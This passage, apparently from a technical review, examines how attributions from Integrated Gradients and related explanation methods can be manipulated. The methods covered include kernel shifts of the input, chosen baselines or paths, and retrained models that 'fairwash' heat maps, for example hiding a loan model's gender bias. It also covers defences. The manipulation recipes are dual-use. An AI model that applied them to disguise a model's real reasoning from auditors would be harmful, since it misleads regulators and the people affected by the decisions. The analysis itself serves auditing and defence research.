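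Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so ε = 1 allows a black pixel to become white. This limit is about 32 times the 8 out of 255 that Ghorbani and colleagues used. Simpson and colleagues chose it because a larger change would take the data outside the range of greyscale images. But any two greyscale images differ by at most 1 per pixel, so the limit excludes no greyscale image. It also doesn't guarantee a valid image, because a kernel pattern usually has both positive and negative entries, and a negative entry pushes a black pixel below 0. Resetting that pixel to 0 would generally take the pattern out of the kernel.

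In the medical example, the altered explanation of a malignant case gave high importance to features that had mattered little before, including mean radius and mean perimeter. Without a limit on the change, it is hard to know whether a doctor would have recognised the altered measurements as implausible. For instance, the perimeter of a roughly round cell nucleus is nearly proportional to its radius, so a shift that raised one and lowered the other would describe a nucleus that could not exist.

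The paper shows altered explanations for one input from each dataset. It gives no averages, top-k intersections or comparisons with random noise. The experiments therefore confirm that the attack can change an explanation, but they don't measure how much it changes a typical one at a small ε.

### How far a kernel shift can move the credit

Simpson and colleagues argue that the attribution will differ after a kernel shift, but they don't calculate the difference. For IG with a fixed baseline, the calculation takes only a few lines.

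The path to the shifted input x + u passes through the point x′ + t(x − x′) + tu at time t. This differs from the matching point on the original path by tu, which the first layer cancels. The gradient at any point z is

∇F(z) = Wᵀ∇f(Wz + b)

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. It depends on z only through Wz, so the gradients are the same along both paths. If Aᵢ is the average gradient with respect to feature i, the attribution is (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · Aᵢ before the shift and (xᵢ + uᵢ − x′ᵢ) · Aᵢ after it. Therefore

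IGᵢ(x + u) − IGᵢ(x) = uᵢ · Aᵢ

The size of each change is at most ε · |Aᵢ|. The changes add up to zero by completeness, because the score is the same. In the two-feature example both average gradients are 0.5, so a shift of (0.2, −0.2) changes the attributions by 0.1 and −0.1.

Simpson and colleagues give an upper bound on the change of (2‖x − x′‖ + ε√n) · L, where ‖x − x′‖ is the Euclidean distance from the baseline to the input and L is the fastest rate at which the score can change. For the same example the bound is 4.4, or 44 times the actual change, and it would still be 4 if ε were zero. Their conclusion that the size of an attack is at most a multiple of ε follows from the exact formula, but not from their bound.

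The formula also shows that the attack has the largest relative effect on pixels close to the baseline. Dividing the change by the original attribution gives uᵢ/(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), so an attribution changes by the same percentage as the feature's distance from the baseline. With a black baseline, pixel values from 0 to 255 and ε = 8, the attribution of a pixel with value 200 can change by at most 4%, and that of a dark pixel with value 16 by at most 50%. Large changes to the bright parts of a heat map would need a much larger ε, such as the one in the MNIST experiment.

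Not every kernel shift changes the explanation. If a network doesn't use a feature, altering that feature is a kernel shift, but the feature's attribution is 0 before and after. The 2025 paper states as a corollary that every symmetry except the identity is an attack on IG, but the corollary omits an assumption in the general theorem behind it that excludes such cases.

Some baselines also cancel the effect. One is the input plus random noise, if the software computes it from the altered image. The baseline then moves by u too, so xᵢ − x′ᵢ and the attribution stay the same for any given sample of noise. The 2024 paper states that kernel shifts work against four common baselines, including this one, but it also proves that moving the input and the baseline together by a kernel vector has no effect on IG. Moving the input by u is therefore equivalent to moving a fixed baseline by −u.

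To find the most damaging kernel shift, an attacker needs optimisation after all, but a much easier kind. Suppose they want to move as much credit as possible into a region R of the image. They have to solve

maximise Σᵢ∈R uᵢ · Aᵢ, subject to Wu = 0 and |uᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

The objective and constraints are linear, so standard software can find the best solution. The attacker doesn't need second derivatives or a softplus surrogate. They need only one attribution, from which they can work out every Aᵢ if they know the baseline and no feature equals its baseline value. In the two-feature network with ε = 0.1, the best kernel shift is (0.1, −0.1), and no perturbation within that limit changes the split more.

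On other networks, optimisation attacks can do far more. The function max(x₁, x₂) equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), so its first layer must compute both x₂ and x₁ − x₂. This layer has rank 2, so no kernel shift exists, yet moving each feature by 0.01 transferred all the credit from one feature to the other. The attack changed the gradients along the path, which a kernel shift never does.

### Explanations that a kernel shift leaves unchanged

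A kernel shift preserves the gradient, so it can't affect a plain-gradient explanation. The same is true of *SmoothGrad* (2017), which averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the input. The shift turns each noisy copy x + a into x + a + u, which has the same gradient. The average is therefore identical if the noise is the same, and with fresh noise it varies no more than between two runs on the original image.

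This contradicts Theorem 5.11 of the 2025 paper, in which Simpson and colleagues state that their symmetries yield attacks on SmoothGrad. They give no separate proof and refer to the one for IG, which relies on the baseline staying fixed when the input moves, but SmoothGrad has no baseline. They also show that SmoothGrad gives the same attribution when the network, the input and the noise distribution are all transformed together. A kernel shift changes neither the network's function nor the noise distribution, so the attribution must stay the same. Rotations also fail, because for any one input they amount to kernel shifts.

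The error carries over to LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a linear model to the network's outputs at random points around the input. Simpson and colleagues derive an attack on C-LIME, a version for continuous features, from their theorem on SmoothGrad. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad and C-LIME give the same explanation on average if they use the same Gaussian noise, so a kernel shift leaves the average C-LIME explanation unchanged too.

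The 2025 paper also covers neural conductance, which measures how much of the credit passes through a hidden neuron. A kernel shift doesn't change any neuron's value along the path, so it can't change any neuron's conductance. Simpson and colleagues instead apply their construction to a hidden layer, shifting its values by a vector that the next layer cancels. An attacker who controls only the input would still have to find one that produces those values, and it may not exist.

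The researchers also attacked SHAP in their experiments, although their theorems don't cover it. The attack works on SHAP in principle because SHAP tests different combinations of features. Replacing x₂ with its reference value but keeping x₁ removes half of the kernel pattern, so the two halves no longer cancel. The table compares the methods on ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), with a reference input of (0, 0) where the method needs one. For SmoothGrad, the noise in each feature has a standard deviation of 0.5.

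| Method | Explanation at (1, 1) | Explanation at (1.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| SmoothGrad | (0.92, 0.92) | (0.92, 0.92) |
| Gradient × input | (1, 1) | (1.2, 0.8) |
| IG | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| SHAP | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.4) |

Averaging IG itself over noisy copies doesn't protect it. Each copy still has the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so feature i's attribution changes by uᵢ times its average gradient over all the noisy paths. Kindermans and colleagues likewise found that their constant shifts changed smoothed IG with a zero baseline but not smoothed gradients.

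### Is the new explanation wrong?

At (1.2, 0.8), the first feature is 1.2 above its baseline and the second is 0.8 above. The network weights them equally, so a 60% to 40% split correctly explains how the score rose from 0 to 1, just as a 50% to 50% split did for (1, 1).

The rotation example is similar. When the three values each moved along by one place, their attributions moved with them. Crabbé and van der Schaar call this equivariance and argue that a faithful explanation of feature importance should have it. Yet the rotation also meets all three of Simpson and colleagues' conditions for an attack, because the third requires only that the explanation change, regardless of whether it should.

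Kindermans and colleagues would object to the new explanation because they propose that an explanation should be no more sensitive to a transformation of the input than the model is. The first layer produces the same numbers for (1, 1) and (1.2, 0.8), so the difference between the two attributions comes entirely from the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, by which IG multiplies the average gradient.

The disagreement matters more for images than for two numbers. Suppose an attacker uses a pattern from the kernel to add a faint 3 to an image of a 5, and parts of the 3 show up in the heat map. Changing any highlighted pixel alone affects the score, but removing the whole pattern would not, because its contributions cancel. Someone who concluded from the heat map that the network had responded to the shape of a 3 would be wrong, even though every attribution was computed correctly.

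### Which networks have a kernel?

Simpson and colleagues used first layers with at most 16 neurons, which guaranteed a nonzero kernel, but many practical networks have much wider first layers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations*, studied kernel shifts as a way to hide private images from people while keeping them usable by a network. They point out that a layer's kernel contains only the zero vector if the layer has at least as many outputs as inputs and the columns of its weight matrix are linearly independent.

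This rules out exact kernel shifts on many convolutional networks. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the first layer of ResNet-50 turns them into 802,816. Each neuron in that layer takes input from a patch of 7 × 7 pixels in three colour channels, or 147 values. Only 64 neurons share each patch, so many patterns cancel within a single patch, but the patches overlap, and a pattern has to cancel in every patch it touches. The construction by Simpson and colleagues does give a symmetry group for convolutional networks, as they state, but this group may contain only the identity transformation.

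Vision transformers divide the image into patches that don't overlap and multiply each one by the same matrix. This matrix must have a nonzero kernel whenever a patch has more values than the vector that represents it. *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports the size of this kernel for several pretrained models.

| Model | Patch size | Values per patch | Length of the patch's vector | Kernel dimensions |
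|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-tiny | 16 × 16 | 768 | 192 | 576 |
| ViT-small | 16 × 16 | 768 | 384 | 384 |
| ViT-base | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 768 | 2,304 |
| ViT-base | 16 × 16 | 768 | 768 | 2 |
| ViT-large | 16 × 16 | 768 | 1,024 | 0 |

An attacker can choose a different kernel vector for each patch. On a 224 × 224 image with 196 patches, this gives the attacker 112,896 dimensions for ViT-tiny, but only 392 for ViT-base with 16 × 16 patches. The larger models are therefore less exposed, unless they also use larger patches.

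ReLU layers give an attacker some extra freedom. Chen and colleagues note that changes which keep a neuron's input negative have no effect on later layers. These changes work only for particular inputs, and they need not be kernel shifts. They can still alter the IG attribution, because a neuron that is off at the end of the path may have been on earlier. For F = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) with baseline (0, 0), the score is 0 at both (1, 1) and (1.2, 1), but the attribution changes from (−0.5, −0.5) to about (−0.55, −0.45).

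Where no exact kernel exists, an attacker can look for directions that the first layer nearly cancels. *Catch-Only-One* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measured these directions by their singular values, the factors by which W scales a vector. For ViT-B with 16 × 16 patches, the largest singular value was 9.57 and the median was 0.048, so in half of the directions a change reaches the second layer at no more than about 0.5% of the maximum strength.

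The aim was to make images usable by one chosen network and useless to all others. Strong random noise was added in the chosen network's weak directions, at a level that normally changes pixels by about 10% of their range. On ImageNet, ViT-B's accuracy fell only from 81.6% to 81.3% and ResNet-50's from 80.3% to 80.2%, although SwinV2's fell from 80.9% to 71.7%. Other networks classified at most 12.9% of the same images correctly. Even a network with the same architecture but different weights scored no more than 1.2%, so an attacker who wants to preserve the label needs the target's weights, or at least those of its first layer.

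Wang, Ma and colleagues measured accuracy, not attributions. If the gradients along the path stay nearly the same, the formula for exact kernel shifts gives a rough estimate of how such noise would affect IG. With a black baseline, noise that typically changes pixels by 10% of the pixel range would alter a mid-grey pixel's attribution by about 20%, and it would be visible in the image.

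## How can the baseline, the path or the model along the path be exploited?

An attacker who runs the explanation software or trained the model can manipulate an explanation without changing the input. They can choose a different baseline or path, or alter the model at points on the path that never occur in real data. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that alter the model. For the baseline and the path, they have mostly shown only that attributions depend heavily on the choice, which a dishonest operator could exploit.

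### Many baselines have a score of zero

On the network F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) shifts all the credit at the input (1, 1) to x₂, although F is 0 at both baselines.

An attacker can also get any other split. For any number s, the baseline (1 − s, s) has a score of 0 and lies on the network's kink. Both partial derivatives are 1 from there to (1, 1), so each feature's attribution equals the change in its value, and the attribution is (s, 1 − s). The baseline (−6, 7) produces the absurd attribution (7, −6). Even if both features have to stay between 0 and 1, the attacker can choose any split from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Completeness holds for all of these baselines.

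Kindermans and colleagues showed on photographs that two baselines can produce different IG heat maps for the same VGG-16 network. This is evidence that IG is sensitive to the choice of baseline, but they didn't search for a baseline that would produce a particular false map.

For a smooth network, there is a limit on how far a change of baseline can move the attribution. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, proved that for any two baselines b and b*,

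‖IG(x; b) − IG(x; b*)‖ ≤ (G + ½ · L · ‖x − b*‖) · ‖b − b*‖

Here G is the largest partial derivative along the paths, and L limits how fast the gradient can change. The bound has the same form as the one for a change in the input, except that the path points nearest the baseline now move the most. It offers much less protection because an attacker who changes the input has to stay within ε, while changes to the baseline have no such limit. For example, replacing a black baseline with a white one changes every pixel by its full range.

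### What the common baselines leave out

IG multiplies each average gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so a feature that equals its baseline value gets no attribution, even if the network depends on it heavily. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) lists this as a disadvantage of the zero baseline, since features with values near zero never appear in the map.

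The network F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) detects a bright pixel next to a dark one, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Its score at (1, 0) is 1.

| Baseline | Score of baseline | Attribution at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) |

The network needs both pixels, but a black baseline gives the dark pixel zero attribution, and a white baseline does the same to the bright pixel. Similarly, if a bank codes women as 0 and men as 1 and uses a zero baseline, gender gets zero attribution for all women, even those the model rejected because of their gender.

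Other common baselines have the same weakness, but for different features. A blurred copy of the image nearly equals the original wherever the image is smooth, so the inside of a large, uniform patch gets little credit. If the baseline is the dataset average, income gets no credit when an applicant's income is average.

Expected gradients, a variant of IG, uses many training examples as baselines and averages the resulting attributions. A feature therefore doesn't automatically lose its credit because its value matches a single baseline, but whoever picks the examples still influences the result. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at the input (1, 1), a sample with nine copies of (1, 0) and one of (0, 1) gives attributions of (0.1, 0.9).

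In *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) average attributions over baselines on the original straight line. They proved that, with uniform sampling, this is the same as multiplying the gradient at each path point by t before integrating. If the gradients contain independent random noise, the variance of the attribution falls to a third, which they confirmed on three small functions with artificial noise. But the attributions still depend on where the line starts. On the two-feature network, they are (0.375, 0.375) when the line starts at (0, 0) and (0, 0.5) when it starts at (1, 0). They also sum to F(x) minus the average score along the line, instead of F(x) − F(x′), so an auditor has to adapt the completeness check.

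*FRInGe* (2026) defines the reference in terms of the network's predicted probabilities, which avoids having to pick a reference image by hand.

### Medical baselines

A counterfactual baseline is an altered version of the input that no longer contains what the network detected, such as the same patient's scan without the disease. Geiger and colleagues argue that medicine needs such baselines because the absence of a signal can be a symptom. In pressure recordings of the oesophagus (manometry), low values can mean that normal muscle contractions are missing. A zero baseline matches those values, so IG suppresses the credit where the disease is.

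The healthy versions came from two methods. One compresses the image into a short code, adjusts the code until the classifier's output is "healthy", and converts it back into an image. The other adds noise to the image and removes it with a diffusion model that steers the result towards the healthy class. The table compares the baselines on images in which the diseased region had been marked, and gives the share of total attribution that fell outside that region.

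| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (black) | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| One (white) | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| Blurred image | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Random noise | 92% | 94% | 82% |
| Average image of healthy patients | 81% | 91% | 83% |
| Expected gradients, 50 training images | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| Counterfactual, compressed code | 72% | 88% | 61% |
| Counterfactual, diffusion | 75% | 85% | 60% |

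On brain scans, switching from a black to a white baseline raised the share of attribution outside the marked region from 65% to 84%, with the same network and images. No conventional baseline did best on all three datasets, so an operator could defend several choices. The counterfactual baselines did better overall, but even they put at least 60% of the attribution outside the marked region.

Geiger and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they knew the true counterfactual. They added tumour-shaped objects to healthy brain scans and used the untouched scans as perfect baselines. As they moved the baseline from the untouched scan towards a black image, the heat maps became steadily worse.

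These tests measure whether the map highlights what a doctor would expect, which may differ from what the network uses. The researchers made a reference map with no credit outside the marked region and removed the pixels it highlighted. If the network relied on those pixels, its confidence should have dropped quickly, but it did not do so consistently on any dataset. The network may have used information elsewhere in the image, or the removal may have produced images too strange to be informative.

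A counterfactual baseline could hide a network's dependence on a medically irrelevant feature. Suppose a network's score is x₁x₂, where x₁ is the lesion and x₂ is a marker that one hospital prints on its scans. For the input (1, 1), a zero baseline gives the attribution (0.5, 0.5), which reveals that the network depends on the marker. A generator that removes only the lesion produces the baseline (0, 1), which also has a score of 0, but the attribution becomes (1, 0). The explanation now looks medically sound because it credits only the lesion. An attacker who controls the generator can therefore decide which features can receive credit. Geiger and colleagues did not test a deliberately misleading generator.

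### Changing the route

The choice of path can affect the attributions as much as the choice of baseline. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) with the baseline fixed at (0, 0), raising x₁ to 1 and then x₂ to 1 gives attributions of (0, 1), and the reverse order gives (1, 0).

The score starts to rise when the path crosses the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. If the path crosses once, at (p, 1 − p), each feature's attribution is the change remaining in that feature after the crossing, which gives (1 − p, p). IG's straight path crosses at (0.5, 0.5). A path that detours through (−6, 7) gives (7, −6), the same attributions as using (−6, 7) as the baseline.

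The path affects the attributions only if the features interact. For the function 3x₁ + 2x₂, every path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives attributions of (3, 2), because the effect of changing one feature doesn't depend on the other's value. Neural networks contain many feature interactions, so different paths can give very different attributions.

An operator who secretly changes the path is no longer computing IG, and an auditor who has the model and the baseline can discover this by recomputing the attribution. Detecting the change is harder when the official method's path varies between inputs, or when the report doesn't name the path. Sarpong and Commey describe the baseline and the path as mathematical choices that users rarely see, and want researchers to report them.

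### Steep slopes beside the straight line

Points on a straight path are often off-distribution, meaning that they differ from anything in the training data. The midpoint between a black image and a photograph is a darker photograph, which is fairly harmless, but the midpoint between two patients' scans shows two overlapping sets of organs. Training does little to make the network behave sensibly at such points, yet IG gives them as much weight as any others.

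Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, studied such paths in image classifiers. In one example with a black baseline, the score hardly changed over the last 70% of the path, yet the gradients there remained large. This is possible because the score's rate of change along the path is a sum over all the features, in which large positive and negative terms can cancel. If two background pixels both rise by 1 and have average slopes of 40 and −40, they get attributions of 40 and −40. These sum to 0, so completeness holds, but the heat map has two bright spots in the background. The researchers found that the gradients at different steps tended to resemble each other, so such errors accumulated along the path instead of averaging out as hoped.

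Large gradients also mean that nearby inputs can have very different scores. Kapishnikov and colleagues describe a point on the path with one neighbour that scores very low and another that scores very high. The published abstract of *Guided Integrated Gradients* calls these "adversarial examples". They come from steep slopes that the network acquired in ordinary training, which make the heat map noisy even without an attacker.

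Guided IG tries to avoid steep regions by adapting its path to the network. At each step, it computes the gradient and finds the 10% of pixels with the smallest slopes among those that have not yet reached their final values. It moves only these pixels towards the input. Pixels with steep slopes move later, when their slopes may be flatter.

The researchers tested the method on closed loops that ran from an image to two random points and back, adding up the attributions from the three legs. Each feature's attribution for a round trip is zero when averaged over all possible routes, so they treated any remainder as error. On the two-feature network, IG leaves a remainder of (−0.5, 0.5) for the loop (0, 0) → (1, 0) → (1, 1) → (0, 0). Over 10,000 loops from ImageNet photographs, IG's mean squared error was 3.6 to 5.2 times as large as Guided IG's, depending on the network.

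Guided IG also matched human annotations better than IG on photographs. With a black baseline and the Inception network, it scored 0.71 for locating the labelled object, compared with 0.66 for IG, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On retinal images, it scored only 0.62, compared with 0.83 for IG. Making the path pass through 20 anchors, which are points on IG's straight-line path, raised the score on retinal images to 0.86.

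Geiger and colleagues found no such benefit on their medical data. Guided IG's results matched those of ordinary IG with a zero baseline to two decimal places on all three datasets. This is surprising because Guided IG usually takes a very different path, and it may mean that their version stayed close to the straight line.

### Can an attacker steer an adaptive path?

A path that depends on the network's gradients gives an attacker something new to manipulate. Consider

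F = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.01 · x₁ · (1 + x₃) + 0.02 · x₂

with a baseline of zero for all three features. Suppose Guided IG moves one feature at a time. It starts with x₃, whose slope is 0 as long as x₁ is 0. The slope for x₁ is then 0.01 · (1 + x₃), and the slope for x₂ is 0.02. If x₃ has stopped just below 1, then x₁ has the smaller slope and goes next. If x₃ has stopped just above 1, x₂ goes next. Whichever of the two moves last gets nearly all the credit, because the score rises steeply only after the other has reached 1.

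| Input | Score | Guided IG | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0.99) | 1.0399 | (0.02, 1.02, 0) | (0.515, 0.520, 0.005) |
| (1, 1, 1.01) | 1.0401 | (1.02, 0.02, 0) | (0.515, 0.520, 0.005) |

Changing x₃ by 0.02 barely affects the score but reverses Guided IG's explanation, even though Guided IG gives x₃ no credit. IG's attributions stay the same to three decimal places. An attacker who can edit the weights could cause the same reversal by adjusting one of the small coefficients.

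Anchors would limit this effect. With 20 anchors, the path has 21 short segments, and the order in which x₁ and x₂ move matters only in the segment that crosses the kink. The order can therefore shift at most 1/21, or about 5%, of the credit from the ReLU term. But on photographs, the version without anchors generally matched the annotations better, so a user might have to give up some accuracy for stability.

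This example is constructed, and real networks may have few or many such switching points. Kapishnikov and colleagues measured noise and agreement with annotations but did not measure resistance to an attacker. The sudden changes of order that deterred Myana and colleagues hinder gradient-based attacks, but an attacker can work without a gradient by trying many small changes and keeping the best one.

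### Changing the model between the baseline and the input

IG's dependence on off-distribution points is most dangerous when the attacker controls the model.

Start again with ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and add the term

h(x₁, x₂) = c · (x₁ − x₂) · b(x₁ + x₂)

The function b is a triangular bump that rises linearly from 0 at 0.5 to 1 at 1, falls back to 0 at 1.5, and is 0 everywhere else. The extra term is therefore 0 near the baseline (0, 0), where the features sum to about 0, and near the input (1, 1), where they sum to about 2.

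On the straight line between them, x₁ = x₂ = t, so h is 0 there too. Its slopes are not. At the point (t, t),

∂h/∂x₁ = c · b(2t) and ∂h/∂x₂ = −c · b(2t)

The average of b(2t) over the path is ¼, so the attribution becomes

(0.5 + c/4, 0.5 − c/4)

With c = 2 the attribution is (1, 0), with c = −2 it is (0, 1), and with c = 26 it is (7, −6). Changing c doesn't change the score anywhere on the path, so an auditor who checks completeness, or even plots the score from baseline to input, will see nothing unusual. The plain gradient at (1, 1) doesn't change either, so this manipulation affects the path method but not the simpler gradient method.

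The manipulation also changes the attributions of other inputs. Whenever the features sum to at least 1.5, it adds c · x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² to x₁'s attribution and subtracts the same amount from x₂'s. With c = 2, for example, the attribution at (1.1, 0.9) changes from (0.55, 0.45) to about (1.05, −0.05).

The attacker needs data that contains no inputs from the altered region. At (1, 0), the new network's score is 2 instead of 0, so a test set with such inputs would expose the change. If the two features are measurements that are always either both low or both high, the test set won't contain such inputs.

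The same trick works with any number of features. Suppose the attacker wants to change the attribution of feature i by eᵢ, where the changes sum to zero. They add

h(z) = b(τ(z)) · Σᵢ eᵢ · (zᵢ − x′ᵢ)/(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

where τ(z) measures how far along the line the point z lies, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and b is now a bump between 0 and 1 with an area of 1. On the line itself, every fraction equals t, so the sum is t · Σᵢ eᵢ = 0 and the score stays the same. Feature i's slope changes by b(t) · eᵢ/(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which adds exactly eᵢ to its attribution. For a single input and a known baseline, the attacker can therefore produce any attribution that satisfies completeness, as long as features equal to their baseline values keep an attribution of zero. Doing this for a whole dataset is harder, because the added terms must not disturb the scores of other examples.

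### The fairwashing theorem

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) proves a general result of this kind for other explanation methods. It assumes that the data lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are features. MNIST images, for instance, have 784 pixels, but most combinations of pixel values don't look like digits. The paper approximates the surface around each image with 30 dimensions.

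Training determines how the score changes along the surface, where there are examples to learn from, but not how it changes at right angles to the surface. According to the theorem, for a given classifier and target explanation, there is another classifier with exactly the same outputs on the surface and an explanation close to the target. If every explanation is scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean squared difference from the target is at most d/D, where d is the number of dimensions of the surface and D is the number of features. For MNIST, this bound would be 30/784, or about 0.04.

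The proof covers the plain gradient, gradient × input and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation. It does not cover IG on neural networks, because it controls the gradient only on the data surface, and IG also uses gradients at points off that surface, between the baseline and the input. For logistic regression, IG with a zero baseline gives the same attributions as gradient × input, so the result also holds for IG in that case.

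Anders and colleagues give the example of a bank that uses logistic regression to approve loans. The model's weights are 0.9 for gender, coded as 1 for men and −1 for women, and 0.1 for income, so it discriminates heavily against women. The bank adds a third feature, tax, which is always 40% of income. Since 0.4 × income − tax = 0 for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times this expression to the score without changing any decision. The weights for gender, income and tax become 0.9, 400.1 and −1,000.

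These are the IG attributions of the raw score, with a zero baseline, for a man who has a scaled income of 0.5 and pays 0.2 in tax.

| Feature | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Income | 0.05 | 200.05 |
| Tax | 0 | −200.00 |
| Sum | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Gender's share of the total size of the attributions falls from 95% to 0.2%. If the bank publishes a bar chart of the relative sizes, the decision appears to depend on money. Someone who saw the signed numbers might wonder why two very large contributions almost cancel. A path that followed the data would offer no protection here, because the straight path already stays on the data surface, with tax at 40% of income at every point.

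The researchers then manipulated neural networks. They started with an ordinary trained classifier and continued training it with the loss

Σ ‖g(x) − g̃(x)‖² + γ · Σ ‖I_g̃(x) − T‖²

where the sums run over the training images. The first term keeps the outputs of the altered network g̃ close to those of the original network g. The second pulls the altered network's heat maps, I_g̃(x), towards a target T, which was a picture of the number 42. These experiments did include IG, with the following results.

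| Data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Mean squared change in probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 98.97% | 98.95% | 0.0013 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 94.72% | 94.65% | 0.0001 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 92.47% | 91.62% | 0.0071 |

The heat maps for test images not used in the manipulation closely resembled the 42, with a structural similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical). In the examples shown, a single altered network produced the 42 with the plain gradient, gradient × input and IG, which is a path method. The same loss would also work with a target chosen to look plausible, which would be harder to notice than a 42 on every picture. All three datasets contain only small images, at most 32 × 32 pixels.

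### Attacks on larger networks and on data about people

Anders and colleagues built on *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019), in which Heo, Joo and Moon altered the weights of three large ImageNet networks by training them further with an extra penalty on their heat maps. One version of the attack made the maps highlight the border of every image. Another swapped the maps for two objects, so that the explanation for "African elephant" highlighted a fire engine.

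The attack that highlighted the border succeeded on 82% to 97% of 10,000 test images when it targeted Grad-CAM, depending on the network. The researchers set the thresholds for success empirically. The swap worked on about 95% of images for VGG19 with layer-wise relevance propagation but failed almost completely on DenseNet121. Across all the attacks, the networks lost at most about three percentage points of accuracy.

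Heo and colleagues tested whether the altered network relied on different parts of the image than the original had. They disturbed parts of each image in the order of importance given by the original map, and the two networks responded almost identically. Following the altered map's order had less effect than following a random one. The altered network was therefore still using the same parts of the image, and its new heat map was wrong.

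None of these tests included IG or another path method. Heo and colleagues tried to manipulate SmoothGrad, but getting a convincing false map reduced the network's top-5 accuracy by around 10%. They concluded that methods that combine gradients from many points are much harder to fool. That may not be true of IG. SmoothGrad's noisy copies surround the real input, where the network has to remain accurate, but many of IG's points are far from any real input. The attacker can change the gradients there with little loss of accuracy, as the example with the triangular bump shows. Anders and colleagues' results on small images support this, but a test of IG on the ImageNet networks would be more convincing.

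Attacks transferred unevenly between explanation methods. On VGG19, an attack designed to move the relevance-propagation map to the border did so for 88% of images. The same altered network produced false plain-gradient maps for 67% of images and false Grad-CAM maps for fewer than 1%. A successful attack on one of these methods is therefore weak evidence that IG would also fail.

Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn't Trust Me*, did test IG, on networks that make predictions about people. They further trained an already trained network with a penalty on the slope of the loss with respect to one sensitive feature, such as gender, race or age. The penalty does not include IG, so any effect on IG transfers from the attack on the slope.

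Before the attack, IG ranked gender among the five most important features for about 4,510 people in the Adult dataset, which contains census records for predicting income. After the attack, it did so for only 5 people, and gender's average rank fell from about 4 to 11. These figures are averages over ten networks with five hidden layers, measured on the training data.

Accuracy and predictions changed more than they did for the image classifiers. Across networks of different sizes, accuracy on test data fell by 2.7 percentage points, and about 10% of the predictions changed. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, more than 18% changed. The attack therefore meets the weaker constraint on altered models, that accuracy falls only slightly, but not the stricter one, that nearly all the labels stay the same.

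Because so many predictions changed, some of the drop in gender's rank may have been genuine. A network's score could be flat near gender = 0 and near gender = 1 but rise steeply in between. The slope would then be zero at every real data point, which would satisfy the penalty and leave gender with no credit in a plain-gradient explanation. IG with a baseline of 0 would still give gender credit for the rise for anyone coded as 1. Since gender's rank under IG did fall, the extra training probably also flattened the slopes between the two values, at least relative to those of other features.

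Dimanov and colleagues give two reasons to think that the altered networks still used the sensitive feature. The networks were more accurate than those trained with the feature held constant, and in some cases their predictions still changed considerably with its value. The researchers also used three standard measures of fairness to compare how the networks treated different groups. Some networks became fairer after the attack and others less fair, with no consistent pattern, so a regulator couldn't have inferred from gender's low rank that a network treated women and men equally.

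## Which defences work, and what do they guarantee?

Most defences assume that the model's owner is honest and that the attacker can change only the input. Developers can train the network differently, compute the explanation differently, or calculate a limit on how much an attack could change the explanation. A fair test needs an attacker who knows about the defence, since an attack designed for the undefended system may fail simply because it wasn't adapted to the defence.

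### Training with an attribution penalty

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, trained networks to keep their IG attributions stable. Their simpler objective, IG-NORM, is

minimise the average of ℓ(x) + λ · max ‖IGℓ(x → x̃)‖₁

where the average runs over the training images and the maximum over all altered copies x̃ within ε of x. The loss ℓ(x) measures how badly the network classifies x. The penalty applies IG to the loss instead of a score, with the original image x as the baseline and x̃ as the input, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute attributions. At each training step, the program searches for the x̃ with the largest penalty, then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the objective.

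By completeness, the attributions in the penalty add up to ℓ(x̃) − ℓ(x). If the penalty were this sum, with λ = 1, the objective would become the maximum of ℓ(x̃), as in ordinary adversarial training, where the network learns from images altered to make it fail. Chen and colleagues point out that adversarial training controls attributions only weakly, because large changes with opposite signs cancel in the sum. Their second objective, IG-SUM-NORM, combines adversarial training with a penalty on the size of the attributions by minimising the maximum of ℓ(x̃) + β · ‖IGℓ(x → x̃)‖₁.

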